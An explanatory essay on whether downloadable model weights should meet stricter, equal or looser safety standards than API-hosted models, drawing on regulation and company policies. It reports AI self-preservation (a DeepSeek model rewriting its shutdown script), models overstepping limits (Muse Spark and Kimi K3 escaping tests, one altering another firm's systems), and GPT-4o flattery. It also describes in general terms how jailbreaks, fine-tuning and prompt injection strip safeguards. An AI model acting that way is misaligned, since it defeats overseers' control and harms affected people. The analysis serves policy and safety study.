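# Should safeguard adequacy be judged differently for API access and downloadable weights?

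## How models are released and what adequate safeguards means

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models keep a model on their own servers and answer requests over the internet, while others publish the model as files that anyone may download, run and alter. Both usually add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse to help build a weapon. But a safeguard that works on a company's server may do nothing once someone runs the model on their own computer, so it is debated whether downloadable models should meet stricter rules than hosted ones, the same rules, or looser ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that the debate includes both stricter options, such as more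 rigorous testing before release, and looser ones, such as exemptions from reporting duties.

### A range of releases

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inkling 2 Small, which the American company Thinking Machines introduced in November 2026, has 594 billion weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without permission and train it further.

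Most commercial models stay on the provider's servers. Customers reach them through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's own software send requests and receive answers. A fine-tuning API also lets customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The customer supplies the examples, and the provider runs the training on its own machines and keeps the resulting weights. The customer can send requests to the customized model but never receives a copy of it.

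Bengio and colleagues set these options out on a scale, of which the following is a shortened version.

| Form of release | What the user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer alone uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted app | Send requests through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from the user's own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
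| Fine-tuning API | Train a variant that stays with the provider | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with licence limits | Study or repeat the training as well | BLOOM (BigScience) |

"Open-weight" is a more accurate term for the releases in the lower rows than the commonly used "open source", because most developers who publish weights keep their training code and data private.

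The scale describes only what a developer makes available. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) separate release from access, meaning whether a given person can use what has been released. They divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and skill) and utility (such as the languages a model handles or the length of input it accepts). Release and access can differ widely. By their early 2025 figures, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end graphics processors, about $200,000 before the cost of servers, while a hosted copy cost $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. However, a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer.

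An attacker with little money may be unable to run a published model, while an unskilled attacker may be able to use a closed one through a well-designed chat window. The cost of hardware should not count as a safeguard, though, because renting cloud machines by the hour can avoid most of the upfront expense.

Developers also combine forms of release. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) described such a case in July. The full weights of Inkling, Thinking Machines' first model, were on the download site Hugging Face, and customers could also fine-tune the model on Tinker, the company's hosted service. Other firms can also run a published model and add their own filters. When a model is released through several channels, a person who means harm can use the least restricted one.

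A staged release makes a model available in steps over time. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that the newer model was available immediately through Tinker, with closed weights, and that the download was planned for the following week, after outside testers had finished their safety work. A staged release need not end in a download, and how much a developer can learn along the way is a separate question.

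### One request by two routes

Suppose a person asks a hosted model for help breaking into a hospital's computer network. The provider can intervene before the person sends a prompt, by requiring proof of identity or age to open an account or by turning away customers from some countries. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists such "know your customer" checks among the tools that an API makes possible. People can get around these checks by using stolen or leaked API keys.

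The request then goes to an input filter, a separate program that scores messages for signs of harmful use and blocks those above a certain score. The filter is often a small model built for this one task. If the wording is innocent enough to get through, the request reaches the main model, which has had refusal training. The developer trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals, adjusting the weights until a refusal became the likely response. This changes how the model tends to respond but leaves most of its knowledge of computer networks intact, so a person who finds the right phrasing (a "jailbreak") may still get an answer.

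The answer then has to pass an output filter, which can catch plain attack code even when a disguised question got past the input filter. Finally, the provider may keep a log. Staff or software can review it days later, notice that one account has sent forty harmless-looking questions about the same hospital system, close the account and tighten the filters.

All of these layers let some misuse through. Bengio and colleagues describe filters and monitors as widely used and often effective, but imperfect against attacks designed to defeat them. Hosting also lets a developer fix a model after problems are found. When outside evaluators found in 2025 that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for every user.

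Now the same person downloads an open-weight model and enters the same request on a computer at home. There is no account to check, beyond whatever the download site asks for. The developer may have published a filter with the weights, but the user decides whether to run it, and Casper and colleagues call switching it off trivial. Without the filter, the request goes straight to the model.

Refusal training is stored in the weights, so a downloaded model may well refuse a request at first. The user can then rephrase the request any number of times, and nobody counts the attempts. The user can also tamper with the model, which means altering its weights or internal workings so that its safeguards stop working. A common method is to fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies. (Bengio and colleagues use "tampering" to mean secret interference with a system during its development.)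 Often the user doesn't need to do the tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

When someone runs downloaded weights on their own computer, the developer cannot filter the output and receives no log of it. If the developer later discovers a danger and publishes a safer version, the old file still works. Hugging Face and similar sites can take the model down, which is a real obstacle for casual users but not for a determined person who finds a copy elsewhere.

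In late November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI published an evaluation of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that measured part of this gap. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that the model attempted to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without provider-side guardrails and 12% with filters active. The test covered a single behaviour, and it concerned the model's own conduct rather than a criminal's request. Still, the weights were the same in both conditions, and only the 40% rate applies to the model a person would download, before any tampering.

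Customers can also tamper with a model without downloading it. By choosing certain training examples, a customer of a fine-tuning API can weaken the model's refusal training, and Solaiman and colleagues cite research in which this happened to closed models even without malicious intent. But the customer cannot remove the account check, the filters or the log. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places fine-tuning APIs between ordinary API access and open weights because they permit worse misuse than plain requests do, but still let the provider monitor customers' use and cut them off.

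### What "adequate" leaves to be decided

No safeguard eliminates the risk from either API access or downloadable weights, so "adequate" means good enough, which depends on three separate decisions. The first is the risk limit, which is the highest residual risk (the expected harm that remains with safeguards in place) that a developer or regulator will accept. The second is the assumed attacker, defined by how much skill, money, time and access testers assume a person seeking to cause harm has. The third is the evidence required to show that the risk stays under the limit, which means deciding how much testing is needed, who must do it and how certain the conclusion must be.

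Some invented numbers will help to keep these apart. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use a model for some crime, that each success does one unit of harm, and that the regulator's limit is 50 units a year. Then

residual risk = attempts × share that succeed × harm per success.

If 2% of attempts succeed on a hosted service, the risk is 20 units and the model passes. Suppose the developer then wants to publish the weights, and the regulator assumes that attackers can retrain the model. If half of their attempts succeed, the risk is 500 units and the release fails. The regulator applies the same limit to both releases but in practice treats them very differently.

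If attackers instead only type requests and don't modify the weights, perhaps 4% succeed. That makes 40 units, so the download passes as well, although neither the limit nor the model has changed. But if the test was too small to rule out a success rate of 8%, the true figure might be 80. A regulator who accepts the best estimate would approve the release, but one who wants to be confident that the figure is under 50 would not.

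Bengio and colleagues grant that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and their concern is with highly motivated people. But once one expert has removed the safeguards from a downloaded model and posted the result, a novice can use it by typing requests, without ever touching the weights. A test limited to novice attackers will therefore understate the risk unless it gives them access to the expert's copy.

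Companies have begun to vary these terms by type of release. DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy requires separate approvals for hosted service and open weights. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that every model the company plans to publish must be tested without the hosted service's guardrails. This changes the assumed attacker, who now has the model without those guardrails, but not the limit. Thinking Machines assumed an attacker who could do more when it assessed the first Inkling models. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and then measured what those versions could do. For Inkling 2 Small, the company varied the evidence by type of release. It wanted outside testing completed before the model could be downloaded, but not necessarily before the hosted launch.

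Under another DeepSeek rule, Liu reports, the company will publish the weights of a model that matches or exceeds the frontier in a dangerous field only if evaluations show a sufficient safety margin between the residual risk and its red line. This rule is harder to classify because the margin could be either a lower risk limit for downloads or an allowance for error in the risk estimate. Better testing should shrink an allowance for error but leave a lower limit unchanged.

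Much of the disagreement over open weights comes from treating these decisions as one. Someone who calls for a higher bar for downloads may only want the tests to include fine-tuning, and an opponent who insists on the same standard for everyone could agree to that without changing position. Other disputes remain even when the decisions are separated. Two people may assume the same attacker and accept the same test results but still disagree about how much harm is tolerable in exchange for the benefits of open weights, such as independent research or the ability to keep sensitive data on one's own machine.

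There are three main views on what standard to apply. The first is that every release should meet the same limit on residual risk, whatever safeguards that requires. The second is that weights should pass a stricter test than a hosted service, because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards more easily. The third is that weights should be judged by their marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If the 1,000 people in the example could already do 490 units of harm with models they can download today, a new release that brings the total to 500 adds only 10.

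## The case for one risk limit for every release

Supporters of a single limit argue that if a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's network, the patients suffer the same harm whether the criminal downloaded the weights or opened an API account. A regulator would find it hard to explain to those patients why it had tolerated a greater chance of attack by one route than by the other. Supporters therefore want the regulator to apply one risk limit to every release. Only the assumed attacker should change with the release, so a developer may need very different safeguards for a hosted service and a download to stay under the same limit.

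With two limits, a regulator could also ban one release while allowing a more dangerous one. Suppose it tolerates one serious incident a year from a hosted model but only 0.5 from a downloadable one. A download expected to cause 0.6 incidents a year would then be illegal, while a hosted service expected to cause 0.9 would be legal. If downloads had the looser limit instead, a developer whose hosted model exceeded its limit could make it legal by publishing the weights.

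### The limit as a formula

The earlier formula for residual risk had one term for the share of attempts that succeed. It is more useful here to split that term in two, because the model must first give help that is good enough to act on, and the attacker must then carry out the crime. For any one kind of incident, such as a chemical attack,

expected incidents = people who try × share who get working help × share of those who then succeed.

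The result must stay under the limit for every type of release. Most safeguards, such as refusals, filters and bans, reduce the middle term, which is the share of people who get help. The last term depends on the model's capability and on obstacles unrelated to AI, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials.

In the example below all the numbers are invented, and the limit is one incident a year.

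| Release | People who try in a year | Share who get working help | Share of those who succeed | Expected incidents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, hosted | 1,000 | 2% | 1% | 0.2 | Passes |
| Strong model, weights published | 1,000 | 60% | 1% | 6 | Fails |
| Weaker model, weights published | 1,000 | 60% | 0.01% | 0.06 | Passes |

The strong model would lead to an incident about once every five years if hosted, and once every two months if released as a download. The weaker model meets the risk limit as a download, even though its safeguards hold up no better than the strong model's.

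Dividing the limit by the product of the other two terms gives the largest share of people who can get help without the release exceeding the limit. For the strong model this is 1 ÷ (1,000 × 1%), or 10%. The developer can stay within that figure by any method that works, but must do so for each release. For the weaker model the figure is 1,000%, so the model would pass even if everyone who asked got working help. A single limit therefore doesn't ban open weights, because below a certain level of capability a developer can publish them without relying on safeguards at all.

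The example simplifies by giving every release the same 1,000 attempts. A popular chatbot may attract far more people with bad intentions than a downloadable model that needs expensive hardware to run. With 10,000 attempts, the hosted model in the first row would cause two incidents a year and fail. The regulator also has to decide how many years to count, since a provider can close a hosted service but can't withdraw a file that people have already copied.

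Real estimates would be much rougher than these. Nobody has a reliable count of people who want to carry out a chemical attack, and researchers can't measure the success rate by letting them try. If the estimate for any one term is ten times too high, so is the result, and the published strong model would actually cause 0.6 incidents a year, which is within the limit. A regulator could still use the formula to find out which estimate a decision depends on, but should be wary of treating its output as a measurement.

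### Laws that take this form

The European Union has the closest thing in law to a single limit. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to mitigate the risks those models pose. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply. Its safety chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers what the Act calls systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Every signatory must examine four of them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

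A company that signs the Code must write down in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, usually by defining tiers of model capability. It must then assess the model, add a safety margin and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The procedure is the same for hosted and open-weight models. The company considers the form of release when it estimates the risk and chooses its safeguards. Those safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy".

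The Code's list of factors that can contribute to a systemic risk roughly matches the formula's three terms. It includes the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model, how easily an adversary can remove its guardrails, and what the model can do. Evaluators have to match the skill of the attackers in the scenario they test. The chapter also generally defines a "model" to include versions with few or no safeguards, so a company can't base its case only on the best-protected version.

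But the Code doesn't give a number for the limit. Each company writes its own criteria and may express its estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so two companies could follow the Code faithfully and accept quite different risks.

Some of the remedies also work mainly for hosted models, such as the duty to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risk becomes unacceptable. The Code does list initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe that the Code steers open-weight developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that build on their models. The duties to protect a model's weights from theft do depend on the form of release. They end when a signatory publishes or deletes the weights, because theft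 is then no longer possible.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, also treats the two kinds of release alike. The law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That covers both an API and a download. The law also has a single definition of catastrophic risk, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

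Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they review whether their mitigations are adequate when deciding whether to deploy. So the legislature fixed how large an incident must be to count, but let each developer decide what likelihood of such an incident is acceptable. A developer that chose a high threshold and kept to it would comply.

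The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the framework duty falls only on developers whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A small company could publish the weights of a dangerous model and have far fewer duties. The company's revenue would matter little to a victim, so the argument for one limit counts against this exemption as much as against separate rules for open weights.

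An early New York State Senate print of the RAISE Act came closer to a real limit, though the state later backed away from it. The bill would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, from weapons of mass destruction or certain crimes by the model itself. The developer's written protocol would also have had to explain how its tests covered the possibility that someone would modify the model. The bill would thus have set one limit for every release and assumed an attacker who could alter the weights, although a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

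The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the RAISE Act, replacing those provisions with California's definitions and nearly the same framework duties. Its transparency section contains no such ban. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' required frameworks as identical. The main differences include the deadline for reporting a serious incident (72 hours in New York, 15 days in California) and the maximum penalty for repeated violations ($3 million in New York, $1 million in California). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

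Illinois has since passed a broadly similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework by September 2026. That month, Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted that all three states would accept equivalent federal standards for some of the duties they impose.

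### Company frameworks

Several developers adopted rules of this kind before any law required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes twelve company policies side by side. Some of the companies may have revised their policies since.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. Anthropic has a similar threshold for models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make or obtain a biological or chemical weapon and use it. Anthropic pairs each threshold with safeguards meant to reduce the risk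 to an acceptable level.

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Amazon promises appropriate safeguards for any model that crosses its critical thresholds. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and says it will stop development if the model reaches the critical level and mitigation is impossible. METR counts all five companies among the nine whose policies include conditions for halting a deployment.

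These thresholds depend on what a model can do, regardless of how the company releases it, and they correspond roughly to the last term of the formula. A company can release a model below them in any way without special safeguards. For a model above them, a company that relies on filters for its hosted service needs some other protection before it can publish the weights. OpenAI applied its framework this way in 2025, when it compared a deliberately retrained version of gpt-oss with the High threshold before publishing the weights. DeepSeek's policy is an exception because it has a separate approval for open weights.

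The choice of baseline also affects whether a developer can defend a release by pointing out that a rival's model is just as dangerous. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures one of its weapons thresholds against a world without generative AI. SB 53 excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). These three baselines rule out that defence, which is the basis of the marginal-risk view, but Meta's word "uniquely" leaves more room for it.

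No company puts a number on "sufficiently minimised" or "acceptable" in the passages that METR quotes. Özcan and colleagues warn that one company may freely publish model weights that another would consider too dangerous to publish. They add that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own framework, which did not commit it to do so. Even if each company applied one limit to all its releases, the public would still face a different limit from each company.

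### Whether the US government should review open-weight models

In 2026 the Trump administration began a voluntary safety review of advanced models. Little about it is public, but it apparently leaves out open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls this exclusion a mistake. MacCarthy attributes it partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks they should still be reviewed. On this view, a developer should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not it publishes the weights, which is a separate business decision.

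One of MacCarthy's examples is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a hosted model, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly, and it then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed the incident on 5 August, about four weeks after putting the model on its public API. A few days later, the company promised to publish the weights of the newer version 1.2 within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). MacCarthy sees no sense in testing version 1.2 less rigorously just because its weights will be public. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also got out of its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

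The argument is strongest for accidents like these. Nobody had to remove a safeguard or intend any harm, so the difference between an attacker with the weights and one with an account hardly matters. A business that runs the model on its own machines could have the same accident as a customer of the hosted version, though it might notice the accident later because no provider is watching.

A common objection is that reviewing a model for deliberate misuse would be pointless, because reviewers would approve it with its guardrails in place and criminals would use a copy without them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. This is true, but it leaves out how much easier removal may be for one kind of model than for the other. In the invented example, the safeguards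 count as "removable" in both cases, though they fail for 2% of people on the hosted service and 60% with the download.

Reviewers should still test a model whose guardrails are easy to remove, but they should test it with the guardrails off. The EU Code already requires companies to give their evaluation teams access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. If that version can't cause serious harm, the release passes, no matter how easily people can alter it. If it can, reviewers find out while the developer can still keep the weights private.

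Such a test must measure more than whether the model answers. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an altered Chinese open-weight model how to make poliovirus for a pandemic and received an answer. This is good evidence that refusal training had stopped working, but it doesn't establish that the answer was correct or that a person without laboratory training could have used it. The expected number of incidents depends on both.

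A review also needs some way to keep a model that fails it off the market. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that people around the world copy published weights within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented cloud machines, and that US law can reach those businesses. Forcing a dangerous model off these services would deter ordinary users, even if it didn't stop everyone. To deal with suppliers and users abroad, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, and suggests making access to the US market conditional on safety compliance to give the US more leverage in the talks.

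Both may be right about different people. Blocking the main sites would help when the danger comes from many casual offenders, but for the worst harms, a few determined offenders matter most. Reviewing a model before its first download is therefore far more valuable than banning it afterwards.

### The effect on the strongest open models

A single risk limit could fall mainly on developers who publish weights, even though it applies to every release. In the invented example, a hosted model that helps 2% of people stays within the limit until 5% of those people succeed, while a download that helps 60% exceeds it once about 0.17% of them succeed. The hosted model can therefore be thirty times as useful to a criminal and still pass. As models improve, a hosted provider can add filters and checks, but a developer who wants to publish weights has fewer ways to compensate, so the strongest open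 models would be the first to exceed the limit.

The best open-weight models have probably reached the level at which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decided that their own models needed more protection. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe how the three companies strengthened the safeguards on new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. Open-weight models were then less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the gap to the best publicly available closed models was about three months by December 2026. These comparisons cover general ability and may not hold for biology.

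Supporters of a single limit can accept this result. If publishing a model would lead to six attacks a year and the limit is one, the limit is meant to prevent the release. Someone who thinks the benefits of open models justify more risk can argue for raising the limit, but would have to accept the higher limit for hosted models too.

They can also point out that a developer may reduce the last term of the formula instead of the middle one, by making the model less capable of the harm in question. The update by Bengio and colleagues cites evidence that leaving harmful topics out of the training data can prevent misuse of open-weight models more robustly than other methods. Attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" such topics have done worse, and researchers have reversed them by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering seems to work better against complex tasks such as weapon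 development than against simple ones such as writing offensive text. It is also less promising for cyberattacks, because attackers need the same coding skill that makes a model valuable to programmers. Overall, Bengio and colleagues consider the methods for protecting open-weight models immature.

But the three companies acted because they couldn't rule out a danger, not because they had measured one. A regulator that required the same certainty before any weights were released might block models whose true risk was well under the limit.

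### When hosted safeguards fail

Critics of strict rules for open weights often reply that hosted models are insecure too. The 2025 update partly supports them, reporting that sophisticated attackers given ten tries could get past a model's safeguards about half the time using prompt injection, which means giving the model inputs designed to circumvent those safeguards. The results cover major models released up to July 2025, and the success rate had been falling.

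If half of the people in the invented example got working help from the hosted model, it would cause five incidents a year instead of 0.2. It would then exceed the limit, and the download, at six incidents a year, would be only slightly worse. This is an objection to rules that take hosted safeguards on trust. A single limit already deals with it, because the hosted release has to pass the same test as the download, and keeping the weights private isn't enough to pass.

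The figure also depends heavily on the number of tries. If tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, a 50% chance of success over ten tries means about a 7% chance on each. A provider that reliably closed an attacker's account after three tries would reduce the overall chance to about 19%. Someone with a downloaded copy could try a hundred times and would almost certainly succeed. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real attackers learn from their failures and open new accounts. Still, two releases with identical refusal training can differ greatly in risk if one allows many more tries, so a single success rate for "the model" is not enough to compare them.

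### What a limit on harm leaves out

A limit on harm doesn't depend on how useful a release is. For example, a limit of one incident a year would allow a model that would cause 0.9 and is useful mainly for writing advertisements, but prohibit one that would cause 1.1 and lets hospitals analyse patient records on their own computers.

The benefits of open models are real but hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of their economic effects and had to infer them from related fields. They cite an estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU economy, and another that open-source software contributes about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. None of these figures measures what the public would lose if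 a developer offered a particular model through an API and kept the weights private. A regulator would need this comparison, since a hosted service also provides many of a model's benefits.

One answer is that benefits should influence where the limit is set but not decisions about individual releases. California's legislature did something like this in SB 53. The bill's findings call for balancing the technology's benefits against its risks, but the duty to review mitigations before deployment mentions only the risks. Weighing benefits case by case would usually mean relying on the developer's estimate, and the developer has a commercial interest in a large one. The people who would die in an attack may also be different from those who gain from the release, and they have no say in the decision.

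This answer is more convincing for catastrophes than for lesser harms. Few people would accept an extra mass-casualty attack in return for cheaper software, but most accept some additional fraud in return for a useful technology, and how much depends on how useful it is. A regulator with one limit for fraud can raise it for every release if open models turn out to be very valuable, but that would also allow more fraud through hosted services, which may offer no extra benefit in return.

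## The case for a stricter test before weights are published

A provider can fix or withdraw a hosted model when a serious flaw turns up, but open-weight models, as Özcan and colleagues put it, come with "no undo button". Because of this difference, supporters of a stricter test for downloads argue that a mistake about a published model lasts longer, and that the developer may never find out how much harm the mistake did. Their argument doesn't depend on the published model being more dangerous on the day of release.

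### How long a mistake lasts

Suppose that a model has a flaw which lets people get working help with some crime, and that ten people a day take advantage of it. (The numbers are invented.) On a hosted service, the provider discovers the flaw and fixes it 30 days after launch, by which time people have exploited it 300 times. If the developer has published the weights, the flaw remains in every copy. People go on exploiting it until the model is so outdated that they move to something better, say after 540 days and 5,400 misuses. In general,

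exposure = misuses per day × days the flaw stays usable.

The daily rate is the same in both cases, so the download causes 540 ÷ 30 = 18 times the exposure.

This ratio depends on the two durations. If the provider took 90 days to fix the flaw, the ratio would fall to six. If interest in the downloaded model faded steadily over the 540 days instead of stopping all at once, it would be about nine. The rates of misuse may also differ, and a hosted service that attracted eighteen times as many offenders would cancel the difference. But 540 days could also be far too short, because someone who wants help making a poison can keep using an old model that is good enough for the task long after programmers have switched to a better one.

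The developer of a published model is also less likely to notice the flaw. After a release, DeepSeek plans to follow press coverage and research about its models and to take reports through a public contact channel, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx. DeepSeek may learn of a flaw this way once somebody writes about it, but a criminal who has found one has good reason to keep it secret.

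Licence terms don't make up for inadequate safeguards. DeepSeek's terms cover the main dangers the company has identified, but they only help if someone can enforce them. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

### Why uncertainty counts for more

Tests before release can make a serious flaw unlikely, but they can't rule one out. Suppose testers put the chance of a flaw at 10%, and that a flaw would cause 0.1 units of harm a day. Over the periods above, it would cause 3 units of harm on the hosted service and 54 as a download. Given the 10% chance of a flaw, the expected harm is 0.3 units for the hosted release and 5.4 for the download. If the limit is one unit of expected harm over the life of a release, only the hosted release passes.

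To publish the weights, the developer would have to get the chance of a flaw below 1 ÷ 54, or about 1.9%. The hosted release would pass with a chance as high as 33%. So the developer must be much surer that the downloadable release has no flaw, even though the regulator hasn't lowered the limit.

Wrongly holding back a safe model is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing an unsafe one. Özcan and colleagues recall that OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, citing safety concerns, and the company published gpt-oss later that year. If OpenAI had published first and then found a problem, it could not have reversed the decision. This favours waiting whenever a delay is likely to produce useful evidence, but less strongly when the developer has already run every test it can think of.

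Özcan and colleagues go further and warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. That is too strong as a general rule. If people have had models of a certain ability for years without a known catastrophe, we should lower our estimate of the risk from another such model at least a little. But we can infer very little from that record about much more capable models. If the first clear evidence of danger is an attack, the weights that made it possible will already have spread.

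### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

One of the most detailed versions of a stricter test comes from DeepSeek, which publishes its own best models. DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website but had removed it by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) by the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha). The report drew on copies that users had saved and gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be revising the policy, or may have withdrawn it.

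DeepSeek begins the summary by committing to open weights. It says they speed up research, let outsiders check how a model behaves, and keep data under the user's control. But it assesses publishing weights separately from offering a hosted service.

The assessment covers four areas of risk, much like those in the EU's Code of Practice: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation includes swaying a few powerful decision-makers as well as deceiving large numbers of people. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a report for the Beijing News (赵, 2026), loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Examples include a model copying itself or resisting changes to its goals.

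In each area, evaluators answer three questions in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu illustrates the second question with deception, where DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is sensible for a hosted model but less reassuring for a downloadable one, because a user who can retrain the model can change its inclinations.

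DeepSeek's test without service-level safeguards has the same problem. 赵 describes the test as a way to approximate the model that outsiders will have, but the test doesn't include fine-tuning by a determined attacker, so a model might pass mainly because its refusal training was still intact.

DeepSeek then assigns the model a level in each area by comparing it with the strongest existing models that anyone can download and the leading ones that companies offer only through controlled access. The model's overall ranking doesn't affect these levels. The table combines the accounts by 程 and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

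| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis showing a sufficient safety margin, recorded internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

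At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would qualify, unlike a filter on the company's servers.

The levels measure a model's position relative to its rivals, not its danger. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill, the best hosted model scores 75, and DeepSeek's new model scores 65. The new model is at L2. If another company then publishes weights that score 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, though its hacking skill has not changed. This brings part of the marginal-risk view into a policy that otherwise sets a higher bar for weights. The ordinary assessment at L1 must also cover more and more capable models as the field advances.

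The red-line analysis is meant to measure danger independently of rivals. A red line is an outcome the company regards as unacceptable. DeepSeek cites the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for five red lines across the four areas. According to 观察者网, the analysis considers the setting in which people will use the model, the source of the threat, and the ability the model provides. A model might therefore be too close to a red line as a download but not on a hosted service, because more of the people who pose a threat could use the download without supervision.

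Evaluators also estimate the severity and likelihood of each harm, and record how uncertain they are and why. They must record the model's cumulative contribution to the risk as well as its marginal one, which is useful because small increases from a series of releases could add up to a large one. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't proceed with that release, though it could still offer a version with the dangerous ability removed.

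### What DeepSeek leaves to judgement

The safety margin at L3 is the strictest part of the policy, and it would be the hardest for outsiders to check. ChinaTechNews reported that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. Two careful evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the same results showed a sufficient margin, with no figure to settle it. If a company had to write down a number before testing, it would find it harder to adjust the standard after seeing the results. The number would not necessarily be more accurate than expert judgement, because estimates of catastrophic risk are so rough.

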